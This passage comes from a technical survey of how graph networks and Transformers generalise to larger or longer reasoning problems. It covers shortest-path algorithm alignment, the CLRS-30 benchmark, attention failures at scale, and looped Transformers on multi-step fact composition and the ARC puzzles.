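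EpiGNN, the best network on STaR, was the weakest in the table even on problems like those in training. Its design therefore contained assumptions that held in the earlier benchmarks. Off-path reasoning may not explain the whole drop, though, because EpiGNN's probabilities add up to 1. That suits a task with one correct relation per pair, but pairs in NoRA often have several. EpiGNN's original training method also expects a single answer and gave only 21%, so the table shows a version trained differently.

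The Edge Transformer, whose design makes fewer assumptions about the answer, could still fit most problems of the familiar kind. In principle, it can also reach off-path facts, for example by updating the pair of John with himself through Eve and storing there that he is underage. Its score of 11% on the off-path test therefore suggests that training did not find a solution of this kind that extends to more off-path edges.

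Ambiguity made some problems easier. The Edge Transformer with several relations per pair scored 78.5% on backtracking problems with ambiguous facts and 5.6% on those without. Das and colleagues traced the difference to shortcuts in the ambiguous problems.

In a second version of the benchmark, every test problem is a combination of training problems, so a network able to recombine what it learned could solve all of them. The networks still struggled with off-path reasoning. On HetioNet, a dataset about genes, drugs and diseases, EpiGNN did better than the Edge Transformer on the off-path test, so the ranking depends on the kind of relations.

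Two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025, o3 and o4-mini, received the rules in the prompt and did not have to learn them. o3 was almost perfect on problems with no off-path edges but solved none with three off-path edges and a depth of seven steps. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### Relations that only require a comparison

Very little structure is enough for some abstract tasks. *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022) uses tasks from psychology in which a network sees pictures of objects one after another. The network must decide, for example, whether two objects are the same, or complete a row so that it follows the same pattern as another, such as ABA. The test objects never appear in training.

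The paper's network, CoRelNet, turns each picture into a vector $z_i$. It computes the dot product $z_i \cdot z_j$ for every pair, applies a softmax to each row of the resulting table and passes only this table to a small feed-forward network. The feed-forward network therefore receives the similarities between the pictures, but no information about what they look like. Self-attention computes a similar table, but uses it only to mix the pictures' vectors.

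In one test, the network had to judge whether two rows of shapes follow the same pattern. After training on shapes made of five squares, CoRelNet got 97.7% right on shapes made of six, while a Transformer got 50.3%, the level of guessing. When CoRelNet's final layers also received the objects' vectors, its accuracy on new objects fell, because those layers could then memorise the training objects.

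The dot product has to treat both objects in the same way. Self-attention uses different weights for queries and keys, and CoRelNet generalised much worse when given such weights. Training could have made the two sets of weights equal, but did not. The part that turns pictures into vectors needed no training, since random weights already give different objects different vectors.

These results depend on the tasks. When the researchers added background colours that the network had to ignore, random weights were no longer enough, and even trained networks often performed poorly. On a task that asks separately whether two objects share a colour and whether they share a shape, CoRelNet scored 47.2% and the Transformer 89.1%. A single similarity score for each pair cannot easily separate the two properties.

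## Shortest paths and textbook algorithms: graph networks on larger graphs

The longest chains in CLUTRR have ten relations, and combining two of them only requires looking up a rule. Finding the shortest path through a graph also requires adding distances and comparing alternatives, and on a large graph the path may be many times longer than any in training. Exact algorithms for such problems work on graphs of any size, so they provide a clear standard for what a network trained on small graphs should have learned.

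### Bellman–Ford on a graph with four nodes

The Bellman–Ford algorithm computes the distance from one node, the source, to every other node. Each node $v$ has an estimate $d_v$, and in every round all the estimates change at once:

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \left( d_u + w_{uv} \right)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$. Since $w_{vv} = 0$, a node can keep its old estimate.

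Suppose a graph has the nodes S, A, B and C and five edges: S–A with length 4, S–B with length 1, A–B with length 2, A–C with length 1 and B–C with length 5. The source S starts with a distance estimate of 0, and the other nodes start with 20, which is longer than any route.

| Round | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

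In round 2, the candidate distances for A are 0 + 4 through S, 1 + 2 through B and 20 + 1 through C. The smallest, 3, replaces the old estimate of 4. After $k$ rounds, each estimate is the length of the shortest route with at most $k$ edges. The shortest route to C (S, B, A, C) has three edges, so the algorithm needs three rounds to find its length.

One layer of message passing has the same form. If the aggregation is a minimum, the message function $M(h_u, w_{uv})$ only has to add its two inputs and the update function only has to return the minimum, and both of these operations are linear.

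With sum aggregation, the network has to recover the smallest offer from a total. The offers at A (4, 3 and 21) add up to 28, but so do offers of 9, 9 and 10. The messages could carry $e^{-x}$ instead of each offer $x$, and the update could compute $-\ln \sum e^{-x}$. This gives 2.69 for the offers at A, close to the correct 3, but −0.61 for 100 neighbours that all offer 4. The network would have to learn an exponential and a logarithm, and even then its error would grow with the number of neighbours.

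Keyulu Xu and colleagues introduced algorithmic alignment in 2020 and argued that an aligned network needs fewer training examples because each of its parts has only a simple function to learn. In 2021 they extended the argument to inputs outside the training range. A feed-forward network with rectifiers computes a function made of straight pieces, and beyond its training data it continues in a straight line. If it has learned $x^2$ between 0 and 10, for example, it might continue with a slope of 19 and return 290 for $x = 20$ instead of 400. A linear function continues correctly. For shortest paths, the feed-forward part of a network with minimum aggregation only has to learn a linear function, so the network may handle larger distances than it saw in training. Their proof about larger graphs covered a simpler problem, finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has, and it assumed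 infinitely wide networks.

### When a small training error guarantees the algorithm

Alignment makes the right rule easy to learn, but other rules may still fit the training graphs. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved that a few well-chosen graphs can rule these out for Bellman–Ford. Their simplest network has five weights, $a$, $b$, $c$, $p$ and $q$:

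$$h_v' = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( a \min_{u} \mathrm{ReLU}(b\, h_u + c\, w_{uv} + p) + q \Big)$$

The network carries out one round of Bellman–Ford whenever $ab = ac = 1$ and $ap + q = 0$, for example when $a = 1/2$, $b = c = 2$ and $p = q = 0$, so many settings of the weights implement the same algorithm. The training set consists of eight paths with one or two edges. Each rectifier is either on or off, so the network can behave in only four linear ways, and the eight paths are enough to identify the right one. If the error at every node of these paths is below $\varepsilon/20$, the error on any graph is at most $\varepsilon$ times the correct value, plus $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, errors below 0.005 on the eight paths limit the error on a graph with a million nodes to 10% of the correct value plus 0.1.

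Larger networks have more ways to fit the same data, so Nerem and colleagues added a penalty for every non-zero weight. A network with $L$ layers, each built from feed-forward networks of $m$ layers, needs $mL + mK + K$ non-zero weights to carry out $K$ rounds of Bellman–Ford, or 10 when $K = L = m = 2$. Nerem and colleagues prove that no network with fewer non-zero weights can fit the training graphs, and that any network close to the lowest possible penalised loss computes Bellman–Ford with a proportionally small error on graphs of any size.

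The number of non-zero weights changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly. The experiments instead used a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The network had two layers and was trained on two rounds of the algorithm, using small graphs that were mostly short paths. On test graphs with up to 200 nodes, including cycles, random graphs and complete graphs, the average relative error was 0.6% with the penalty and 28.8% without it. The next table gives the percentage error on sparse random graphs with about five neighbours per node. Running the network three times in a row computes six rounds.

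| Nodes | One run, no penalty | One run, penalty | Three runs, no penalty | Three runs, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 9.5 | 0.4 |

In a single run, the error hardly depends on the number of nodes, with or without the penalty, as expected of a network that applies the same local rule everywhere. But the rule learned without the penalty is slightly wrong, and its errors build up when the network runs repeatedly. Good extrapolation therefore required minimum aggregation, the penalty and a suitable training set.

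### Which other algorithms message passing can learn

In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of guarantee to a class of algorithms. Their argument needs a measure of how different two inputs are, under which every possible graph, however large, is close to at least one graph in a finite training set. A penalty limits how much the network's output can change between similar inputs. If the algorithm's output also changes gradually, a small error on the training graphs implies a small error on every graph.

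Networks that aggregate with a minimum, maximum, mean or suitably normalised sum satisfy this condition. Besides Bellman–Ford, the class includes PageRank, which scores web pages by the links that point to them. After a fixed number of rounds, PageRank's error does not depend on the size of the graph. With the usual damping factor of 0.85, thirty rounds bring every score to within 0.01 of its final value. The class also includes problems that can be rewritten as shortest paths, such as the knapsack problem of choosing items with the greatest total value under a weight limit. Each node of the graph records how many items have been considered and how much weight has been used, and an edge that takes an item has a length of minus the item's value. For a fixed number of items, the guarantee then holds for any weight limit.

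The condition fails for an ordinary sum, because a sum can count a node's neighbours. A graph in which all nodes are connected can have any number of nodes, so no finite training set comes close to every case. The guarantee therefore does not cover networks that use a sum, though they might still learn to extrapolate.

Standard message passing cannot solve some tasks, however it is trained. If nothing marks the source node, for example, the network cannot compute shortest-path distances from it. In tests on random graphs with 64 to 1,024 nodes, a standard network had average errors between 0.84 and 0.99, while one able to mark the source had errors of about 0.003. Computing the total weight of the minimum spanning tree, the lowest-weight set of edges that joins all nodes, takes a more expressive kind of network than one that can only mark a node.

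For Bellman–Ford, Wittig and colleagues reduced the training set to $K + 1$ paths for $K$ rounds and replaced the count of non-zero weights with a penalty that training can minimise directly. But the edge lengths in the training paths and the strength of the penalty grow exponentially with $K$. Neither group proves that training will reach a small enough loss, though it did in their experiments with two or three rounds of the algorithm.

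### Transformers on graph connectivity

A Transformer can reach distant nodes in far fewer layers than a message-passing network, but it does not always use this ability. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*) trained two-layer Transformers to decide whether a path connects each pair of nodes in a graph. The training graphs had 20 nodes, and each pair had an 8% probability of sharing an edge. The network received a list of each node's neighbours, so it did not have to extract the graph from text.

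It got every pair right in almost every new random graph of the same kind, but in almost none of the graphs made of two separate chains or two separate cliques (groups in which every node is joined to every other) of ten nodes each. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor adding layers helped.

The network was large enough for both tests. Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified Transformer in which each layer appends its result to the old vector instead of adding it. Let $A$ be the table with a 1 for every pair of nodes joined by an edge and for every node paired with itself. With suitable weights, the attention score between two nodes is the number of neighbours they share, which is the corresponding entry of $A^2$. The layer uses these scores to combine the neighbour lists, which gives $A^3$. A node's vector then covers everything up to three edges away after one layer, nine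 after two, and $3^L$ after $L$. Ye and colleagues prove that no network of this kind with non-negative weights can go further and be right on every graph. The longest distance in a chain of ten nodes is nine, which two layers can just reach. Trained versions of the simplified network with two and three layers were at least 99% accurate for pairs up to 9 and 27 edges apart respectively, and less accurate beyond that.

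The networks failed because training also rewards a shortcut. Two nodes with many neighbours are probably connected in a random graph, and self-attention can easily compare their neighbour counts because it processes all nodes at once. In two separate cliques, every node has nine neighbours, so this shortcut predicts connections that do not exist. Ye and colleagues show that the trained weights split into one part that follows edges and another that compares neighbour counts. Training on disconnected graphs weakens the second part, which predicts false connections there. Training on connected pairs that are too far apart for the network to trace strengthens it, because the network can then only get them right by comparing neighbour counts.

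This explanation suggests removing from the training data the graphs that the network cannot solve. When Ye and colleagues trained the same two-layer Transformer only on random graphs whose longest distance was at most nine, it generalised to the two chains and the two cliques. Including a small share of longer distances did no harm. Training graphs can also be too easy. A one-layer network can handle distances of up to three edges, but it failed at three when its training graphs contained no distances longer than two.

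The Transformer experiments and the shortest-path experiments used different tasks and training sets, so they don't show which architecture is better. They do suggest why a network with minimum aggregation is less prone to this shortcut. If all of a node's neighbours send the same message, the minimum is the same for two neighbours as for nine. Information about the source also cannot cross from one clique to the other, because no edge connects them. In both cases, however, the networks learned the algorithm only after researchers chose the training graphs carefully.

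### Thirty algorithms from a textbook

Connectivity and shortest paths suit message passing particularly well. The benchmark CLRS-30, which Petar Veličković and colleagues introduced in 2022, covers thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, including sorting, searching, string matching, geometry and dynamic programming as well as graph algorithms. The benchmark represents every input as a graph, so a list of numbers becomes one node per number. Many answers are pointers, as in shortest paths, where each node points to the one before it on its route. The networks train on inputs with at most 16 items and are tested on inputs with 64. The score is the percentage of pointers or other answers that are correct.

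CLRS-30 also provides hints, which are optional training targets. For Bellman–Ford, the hints include the successive distance estimates shown in the rows of the four-node example, and the network learns to predict them step by step.

*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) collects results for several earlier networks. An ordinary message-passing network averaged 96.6% on validation inputs with 16 items, so the benchmark is not hard at that size. The table gives accuracy in percent at 64 items for selected tasks.

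| Task | Triplet-GMPNN | Recurrent aggregation | G-ForgetNet | FloydNet, fixed training set | FloydNet, unlimited training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman–Ford | 97.4 | 96.0 | 99.2 | 94.1 | 100 |
| Depth-first search | 100 | 100 | 74.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Articulation points | 91.0 | 26.3 | 98.0 | 93.0 | 100 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 48.5 | 27.5 | 56.3 | 81.4 | 96.2 |
| Heapsort | 49.1 | 93.1 | 57.5 | 99.0 | 100 |
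| Quickselect | 0.5 | 87.1 | 6.3 | 83.7 | 80.3 |
| Matrix chain order | 91.7 | 25.1 | 91.1 | 89.2 | 91.5 |
| String matching (KMP) | 19.5 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 27.4 | 99.4 |
| Average of all thirty tasks | 80.0 | 75.8 | 82.9 | 90.1 | 96.6 |

Triplet-GMPNN, from Borja Ibarz and colleagues in 2022, is a message-passing network that also computes messages from groups of three nodes. It did well on Bellman–Ford and other tasks where each node only has to combine information from its neighbours. It did much worse on heapsort and scored close to zero on quickselect, which finds the item at a given rank in a list.

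In 2024, Kaijia Xu and Petar Veličković replaced the aggregation function with a recurrent network, which makes the result depend on the order of the messages. This helps when the nodes are entries in a list whose order matters, and scores rose from 49% to 93% on heapsort and from 0.5% to 87% on quickselect. It hurts when the nodes are numbered arbitrarily, and accuracy fell from 91% to 26% on finding articulation points, the nodes whose removal would split a graph. Order does not explain every result, because the score also fell from 92% to 25% on matrix chain order, which has an ordered input and finds the way to multiply a list of matrices with the fewest operations. Over all thirty tasks, the recurrent version did worse than Triplet-GMPNN.

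Each intermediate state of these algorithms determines the next, so they don't need a memory of earlier steps. G-ForgetNet, from Montgomery Bohde and colleagues, therefore discards the memory that an ordinary network carries and rebuilds its state at every step from the input and its latest predicted hints. This raised the average score by about three points, although the score on depth-first search fell from 100% to 74%.

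Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning goes further and restricts the intermediate states to a finite set of symbols. It uses hard attention, so each node picks a single other node instead of taking a weighted average. Small numerical errors then cannot accumulate, and researchers can check every possible transition to find out whether the network is correct on graphs of any size. However, the method depends on hints. During training it receives the true state at every step and runs for the true number of steps. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026), it labelled only 79% of nodes correctly without hints in breadth-first search on 64-node graphs. Triplet-GMPNN reached 99.9% on the same task.

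### FloydNet

Like the Edge Transformer, FloydNet keeps a state for each pair of nodes. It is modelled on the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest routes between all pairs of nodes by checking whether a detour through a third node is shorter. Unlike in the Edge Transformer, the weight given to each third node also depends on the pair being updated. FloydNet has no built-in addition or minimum, so it has to learn how to combine two pairs and which third node to use.

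FloydNet's average of 96.6% is almost 17 points above Triplet-GMPNN's, but architecture is not the only cause. The same design and settings gave 90.1% with the benchmark's fixed training set and 96.6% with unlimited newly generated examples, which also raised string matching from 27% to 99%. FloydNet is also large. Yu and colleagues used 32 to 80 layers when training without hints, and a 32-layer version has about 73 million weights.

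Hints helped on six tasks and hurt on most of the others. Depth-first search reached 100% with hints and 75% without, while binary search reached 25% with hints and 94% without. Predicting hints takes so much memory that Yu and colleagues had to use only eight layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hints. The published average takes ten of its thirty scores from runs with hints. Without any hints, the average is 94.8%.

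On random graphs with 160 nodes, ten times the largest training size, FloydNet without hints got 99.3% of nodes right on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and 97.6% on minimum spanning trees. The best message-passing network in the same comparison reached 97.2% and 84.6%. Depth-first search was hard for all the models, and FloydNet's 60.6% was the highest score.

### Three ways soft attention fails on larger inputs

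In the four-node graph, a pair-state layer can update the pair (S, C) through A or through B, by routes of length 5 and 6. If the attention scores are minus these lengths, the softmax gives the routes weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and their weighted average length is 5.27. Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax changes how sharply it separates them. As $T$ approaches zero, the weight on the shorter route approaches 1 and the average approaches 5.

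Mohsenvand identifies three separate reasons why ordinary attention loses accuracy as inputs grow, and shows each of them on a task of its own.

Dispersion means that the weight on the correct item shrinks as other items are added, as it did for Transformers that had to look one step back in longer sequences. The test task is based on the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour, is the same on all three or different on all three. The network has to decide whether two cards on the table complete a set with a given card. Networks trained with 8 cards on the table were right in 72.0% of deals with 364 cards, and the same networks at zero temperature were right in 99.8%.

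Limited resolution is an error in the scores themselves, so zero temperature cannot correct it. In this task, the network receives items that each have a class and a priority between 0 and 1, and it must name the class of the highest-priority item. The trained softmax networks added a small bonus to some classes, and these bonuses differed by about 0.002 to 0.006. With 16 items, neighbouring priorities are about 0.06 apart on average, so the bonuses rarely matter. With 4,096 items, the gap is about 0.0002, so the bonuses determine the answer, and the networks were right on only 36.3% of inputs even at zero temperature.

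Networks that apply the same layer repeatedly can carry errors from one step to the next. In depth-first search, the right answer scored about 15 higher than the best wrong answer at the depths used in training. At greater depths, this margin shrank to between −0.6 and 4.4, and a negative margin means the network gives a wrong answer.

### Zero-temperature attention

Mohsenvand's layer is designed to prevent all three failures. It also keeps pair states. For a pair $(i, j)$, it applies a learned yes/no test $A$ to the pair $(i, k)$ and another, $B$, to the pair $(k, j)$. It then counts the items $k$ that pass both:

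$$N(i,j) = \sum_k A(i,k)\, B(k,j)$$

In the four-node graph, if both tests check for an edge, the count for (S, C) is 2, because A and B each have edges to both nodes. The count is an exact whole number for any input size. The layer computes several such counts with different tests, compares two of them, and passes on only whether one is larger and whether they are equal. It compares the input's numbers in the same way, directly and exactly, so no learned bonus can affect the result. Before each repetition, the network rebuilds its state from the input and these yes/no results, so there are no decimal numbers to drift.

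In the task with classes and priorities, this design was right on at least 99.95% of inputs of every size up to 16,384 items, with each of ten seeds, after training on inputs of at most 16 items. Earlier work had reached 62.7% at 4,096 items. In a further experiment that isolated the effect of the temperature, a network that made the same comparisons but used a soft count was right on 42% of inputs at 4,096 items. With an exact count, the same weights were right on at least 99.96%, so training had found the right rule and the errors came from the soft count.

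On CLRS-30, a version of the network trained without hints averaged 97.04% over three seeds, while FloydNet averaged 96.64% with hints and 94.81% without. The network has fewer than 200,000 weights per task, so size cannot explain its lead over FloydNet. But the result is weak evidence for the full design, because only half of this version's channels use exact counts, the input's numbers enter as learned vectors, and a state of decimal numbers passes from one repetition to the next. The network also reuses one block, while FloydNet's layers have separate weights. It scored higher than FloydNet's published results on 10 tasks, the same on 7 and lower on 13, and it reached only 73% on depth-first search. Mohsenvand had also tested earlier versions on the official test inputs before choosing the final one.

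A stricter version with all three remedies did better where the answer depends only on how numbers compare, getting every test input right on every seed for 9 of 12 such tasks. Depth-first search gives the best evidence of what each remedy contributes. With more repetitions than in the main experiment, the version that carries decimal numbers got 76% to 97% of answers right, depending on the seed. Rebuilding the state from yes/no results raised this to 100% at 64 nodes, but the network still made errors at 128 nodes. Those errors disappeared once the node numbers were also used only in comparisons.

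On shortest paths, the stricter version has a built-in advantage. In a graph of 250 nodes whose farthest node was 63 edges from the source, it found every node's predecessor on all three seeds, while the other version found 58, 27 and 137 of the 250. The layer contains a fixed rule that adds an edge's length to that of a known route and keeps the smaller total. The network learns only which nodes to consider, while the networks of Nerem and colleagues had to learn the addition. Mohsenvand counts these scores as an upper limit, not as learned results.

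As with connectivity, some errors came from the training graphs. One task is to find the strong components of a directed graph, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. Many of the network's errors were in components with several incoming edges from outside, which are rare in small random graphs. Mohsenvand changed small graphs one edge at a time and added those on which trained copies of the network disagreed to the training set. This raised accuracy from 90.0% to 97.1%, and graphs designed by hand to contain the missing cases gave 98.2%.

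The computation needed for pair states grows with the cube of the number of items, which seriously limits their use on larger graphs. The 64-item tests need 64 times as much computation per layer as inputs with 16 items. Yu and colleagues cut FloydNet's memory use considerably by not storing every intermediate result, but the number of computation steps stays the same. On a graph with 1,000 nodes and five neighbours per node, one round of message passing sends 5,000 messages, while one pair-state update processes a billion combinations. However, pair states can need fewer rounds, because joining two known routes can double the distance covered in each round. Depth-first search does not allow this saving, since each step depends on the previous one. Unless a widely held assumption about parallel computation is wrong, the number of rounds it needs must grow much faster than the logarithm of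 the graph's size.

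## Two-step facts and chained sums: Transformers that reuse their layers

In CLUTRR and the shortest-path tasks, the input lists every relation or edge that the network needs. In another kind of task, the network must combine facts that it stored in its weights during training. Suppose the training data contains "Ann's mother is Beth" and "Beth's employer is Corex", and the network must name the employer of Ann's mother. The input is only "Ann, mother, employer", so it omits Beth, who links the two facts. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) notes that models which reliably answer both single questions often fail on the combined one when they cannot write out the intermediate step.

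### Why the second fact is missing

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, reproduced this failure with invented facts. They linked each of 2,000 entities to 20 others using 200 relations, which gives 40,000 single facts. The training set contained all of them and, in one version of the experiment, 273,600 two-step facts built from 95% of the single facts. The network saw the remaining 5% only as single facts. In-distribution tests used new combinations of facts from the 95%, and out-of-distribution tests combined two facts from the 5%.

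An eight-layer Transformer fitted the training set after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on new in-distribution combinations had not exceeded 9.2%. It got almost all of them right after roughly 50 times as many steps, another case of grokking. Its out-of-distribution accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps, and larger networks did no better.

Wang and colleagues attribute the late improvement to how much the network has to store. To memorise the training set, it must hold about 314,000 facts. If it instead looks up one fact and then another, it needs only the 40,000 single facts and a second copy of those that serve as second steps, so at most 80,000. The penalty on large weights during training slowly pushes the network towards the smaller solution. The more two-step facts the training set contains for each single fact, the more storage this solution saves and the sooner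 the network switches to it.

The architecture makes the second copy necessary. Wang and colleagues decoded the intermediate states and swapped them between inputs, and found that the lower layers look up the first fact (Ann's mother is Beth) and the layers above the fifth look up the second (Beth's employer is Corex). Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers cannot use a fact stored only in the lower layers. Training pushes the upper layers to store a fact only if it occurs as the second step of some training example, which the held-out 5% never do. In the out-of-distribution tests, the network still found the linking entity but had no copy of the second fact in its upper layers.

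This account predicts that a held-out fact causes trouble only when it comes second. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found that its networks could answer questions whose first fact was held out, but not those whose second fact was. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* reports that showing the network single facts at the position where the second step takes place does not solve the problem by itself.

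Transformers can combine held-out facts if neither lookup depends on the other. In a second task, the same eight-layer Transformer learned to compare two entities, for example by age, from comparisons that used 90% of the single facts. Again after very long training, it could also compare entities from the other 10%. It looked up both ages in parallel in its lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact.

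### Applying the same layers again

If the upper layers share their weights with the lower ones, every fact is available at both steps. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the last four layers the same weights as the first four. The network then began to combine held-out facts correctly, though much later in training than it learned the in-distribution combinations.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied this reuse of layers more fully. They used the same numbers of entities, relations and facts, and again kept 5% of the single facts out of all combinations. Their network was a four-layer block that they applied once, twice, four or eight times. Applied once, it is an ordinary four-layer Transformer, and it failed completely on the held-out facts. With two loops it learned to combine them, and its accuracy levelled off after about 7,000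 passes through the training data. With four loops this took about 2,000 passes and less time overall, even though each pass required more computation.

An eight-layer Transformer with separate weights in every layer does as much computation as two loops of the four-layer block and has about twice as many weights. It scored zero on the held-out facts however long it trained. Depth and size therefore can't explain the gain, which must come from sharing the weights.

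The looped network first memorised the training set, then solved new in-distribution combinations, and only thousands of passes later combined held-out facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) points out that the upper layers of an ordinary Transformer never learn to use the intermediate result as the input to another lookup, which suggests a reason for the delay. A looped network faces a milder version of this difficulty. From single facts, the block learns to find Beth's employer when the word "Beth" is in the input, but in a two-step question Beth exists only as a vector that the first loop produced. The block has to learn to treat the word and the vector alike.

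### Longer chains and too many loops

Kohli and colleagues also trained networks on longer chains of facts. In their first version of this task, networks trained on chains of up to 40 relations seemed to handle 80, but they were using a shortcut. If Ann and Carl have the same employer, chains that start from them and follow the same relations merge there and stay merged. After many steps, most starting points lead to the same answer, so the last few relations are enough to predict it. In the final version, each relation links the 200 entities one-to-one, so chains that start from different entities and follow the same relations never merge.

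Training began with single facts and chains of two relations. Whenever a network reached 95% accuracy on new chains of the current length, Kohli and colleagues added chains with one more relation to the training set. A network with six loops learned chains of up to 13 relations, and one with eight loops learned up to 16. With the same number of loops at test time, neither could handle much longer chains. When the researchers ran the networks for more loops than in training, the first reached chains of 17 relations and the second 24. Networks trained with four loops or fewer did no better with extra loops.

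The network with eight loops had also trained on longer chains, which could explain its lead. When all the networks trained on chains of up to 12 relations, the one with six loops still reached only 14 relations and the one with eight reached 19. Ordinary Transformers with 8, 16 or 24 separate layers learned shorter chains than looped networks with the same amount of computation, and could not solve chains longer than they had learned.

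One network, whose number of loops varied at random between two and eight during training, needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four relations. It then needed fewer than 8,000 steps for each additional relation, which suggests that it had learned a rule it could apply repeatedly.

But repeating the rule too often makes the answers worse. Kohli and colleagues measured how far the correct entity's score exceeded that of its strongest competitor. This lead grew with each loop up to a peak and then shrank, whatever the length of the chain. The peak was lower for longer chains, so fewer extra loops were enough to cause errors. Training with random numbers of loops slowed the decline, but the network still gained nothing beyond about 15 loops.

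A looped network therefore needs a rule for when to stop. One existing rule stops when the predicted probabilities hardly change from one loop to the next. In these experiments it often stopped too early, because the probabilities can stop changing while they are still spread over many entities. Kohli and colleagues added the condition that the probabilities be concentrated on a few entities. The network then used more loops for longer chains and answered more accurately.

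These results depend on the initial weights. In the main experiments, the initial weights made each loop return its input unchanged. With the usual random initial weights, five runs of the five-loop network varied widely. One did not improve with extra loops, one improved and stayed stable, and the other three improved to varying degrees but got worse with too many loops. The architecture allows the network to learn a repeatable rule, but the quality of the learned rule varies between training runs.

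### Sums on a computation graph

Chains of facts require one lookup after another. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, used a task that combines lookups with arithmetic. The input is a list of equations in which some variables have given values and others depend on earlier ones through addition, subtraction or multiplication. Only the remainder after division by 23 counts. In one example, $x_7 = 20$, $x_{42} = 2$, $x_{88} = 6$ and $x_{115} = 14$, and the network can work out the other variables in two rounds:

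| Round | Equations | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_{23} = x_7 + x_{42}$, $x_{91} = x_{42} + x_{88}$, $x_{55} = x_{88} \times x_{115}$ | 22, 8, 15 |
| 2 | $x_{101} = x_{23} \times x_{91}$, $x_{30} = x_{91} - x_{88} + x_{55}$ | 15, 17 |

The variables and their dependencies form a graph. Altabaa and colleagues compared six designs, training on graphs with up to 32 nodes and testing on graphs with up to 128. They counted an answer as correct only if every value was right.

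| Network | Training targets | State between loops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | Final values | No loops | Fails on all but small graphs |
| Looped Transformer, fixed number of loops | Final values | Vectors | Slightly better |
| Transformer that writes out every step | Every written step | No loops | Nearly perfect up to 32 nodes, limited success up to about 40 |
| Looped Transformer, loops matched to the graph | Values after every loop | Vectors | Better, with a slow decline on larger graphs |
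| The same | Values after every loop | Symbols | Better again on larger graphs |
| The same, trained to correct errors | Values after every loop | Symbols | Nearly perfect at all sizes up to 128 |

Recurrence alone contributed little. The large improvement came with the fourth design, which differs from the second in two ways. The number of loops grows with the depth of the graph, and the network is trained to produce the correct values after every loop. The targets after the first loop are the given values, the second loop adds those that depend directly on them, and so on. These targets serve the same purpose as the hints in CLRS-30. Altabaa and colleagues did not test either change without the other, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

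The fifth design isolates the effect of discrete states. After every loop, the network reduces each position to four symbols, for its type, variable, operation and value, and starts the next loop from those symbols alone. This prevents small errors from building up from loop to loop, as do EpiGNN's probabilities and Mohsenvand's yes/no states.

For the last design, Altabaa and colleagues changed some stored values during training so that the network learned to repair a wrong value in the next loop. This worked only with more layers in the block, probably because the network has to find and correct an old error before it can do the current step.

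The final network generalised to graphs four times as large as any in training, but its designers had supplied much of the algorithm. They chose the four kinds of symbol, trained the network to compute specified values in each loop, and set the number of loops from the depth of the graph. Kohli and colleagues did not give their networks intermediate targets or the right number of loops, and extended chains by about half their training length. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Altabaa and colleagues also chose the settings for the ordinary and looped Transformers that had the best average score over all test sizes, which makes those two baselines look somewhat better than they would on new tests.

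### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model

In 2025, small looped networks drew wide attention because they solved puzzles that much larger language models could not. In June, Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights. It has two recurrent modules, a slow one intended for planning and a fast one for details. An outer loop feeds the network's state back in for up to 16 rounds, and a learned signal can stop the loop early.

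HRM reached 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. In October, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

Several groups then tested which part of HRM produced its results. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replaced the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the Transformer came within about five points of HRM without any tuning, although HRM used more computation. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) found that a single eight-layer module did as well as HRM's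 two four-layer modules or slightly better, and trained in less than half the time. The hierarchy therefore did not produce HRM's results.

The outer loop had a much larger effect. Going from one round to two raised HRM's score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. The rounds mattered mainly during training. Even when it answered after a single round, a network trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round.

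*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that HRM receives training targets at many of its steps, so training with more rounds gives it more targets as well as more computation. The gain from the outer loop therefore cannot be attributed to recurrence alone. Learned halting contributed little, as Ge and colleagues found that HRM was most accurate when it ignored the halting signal and ran for the maximum number of rounds.

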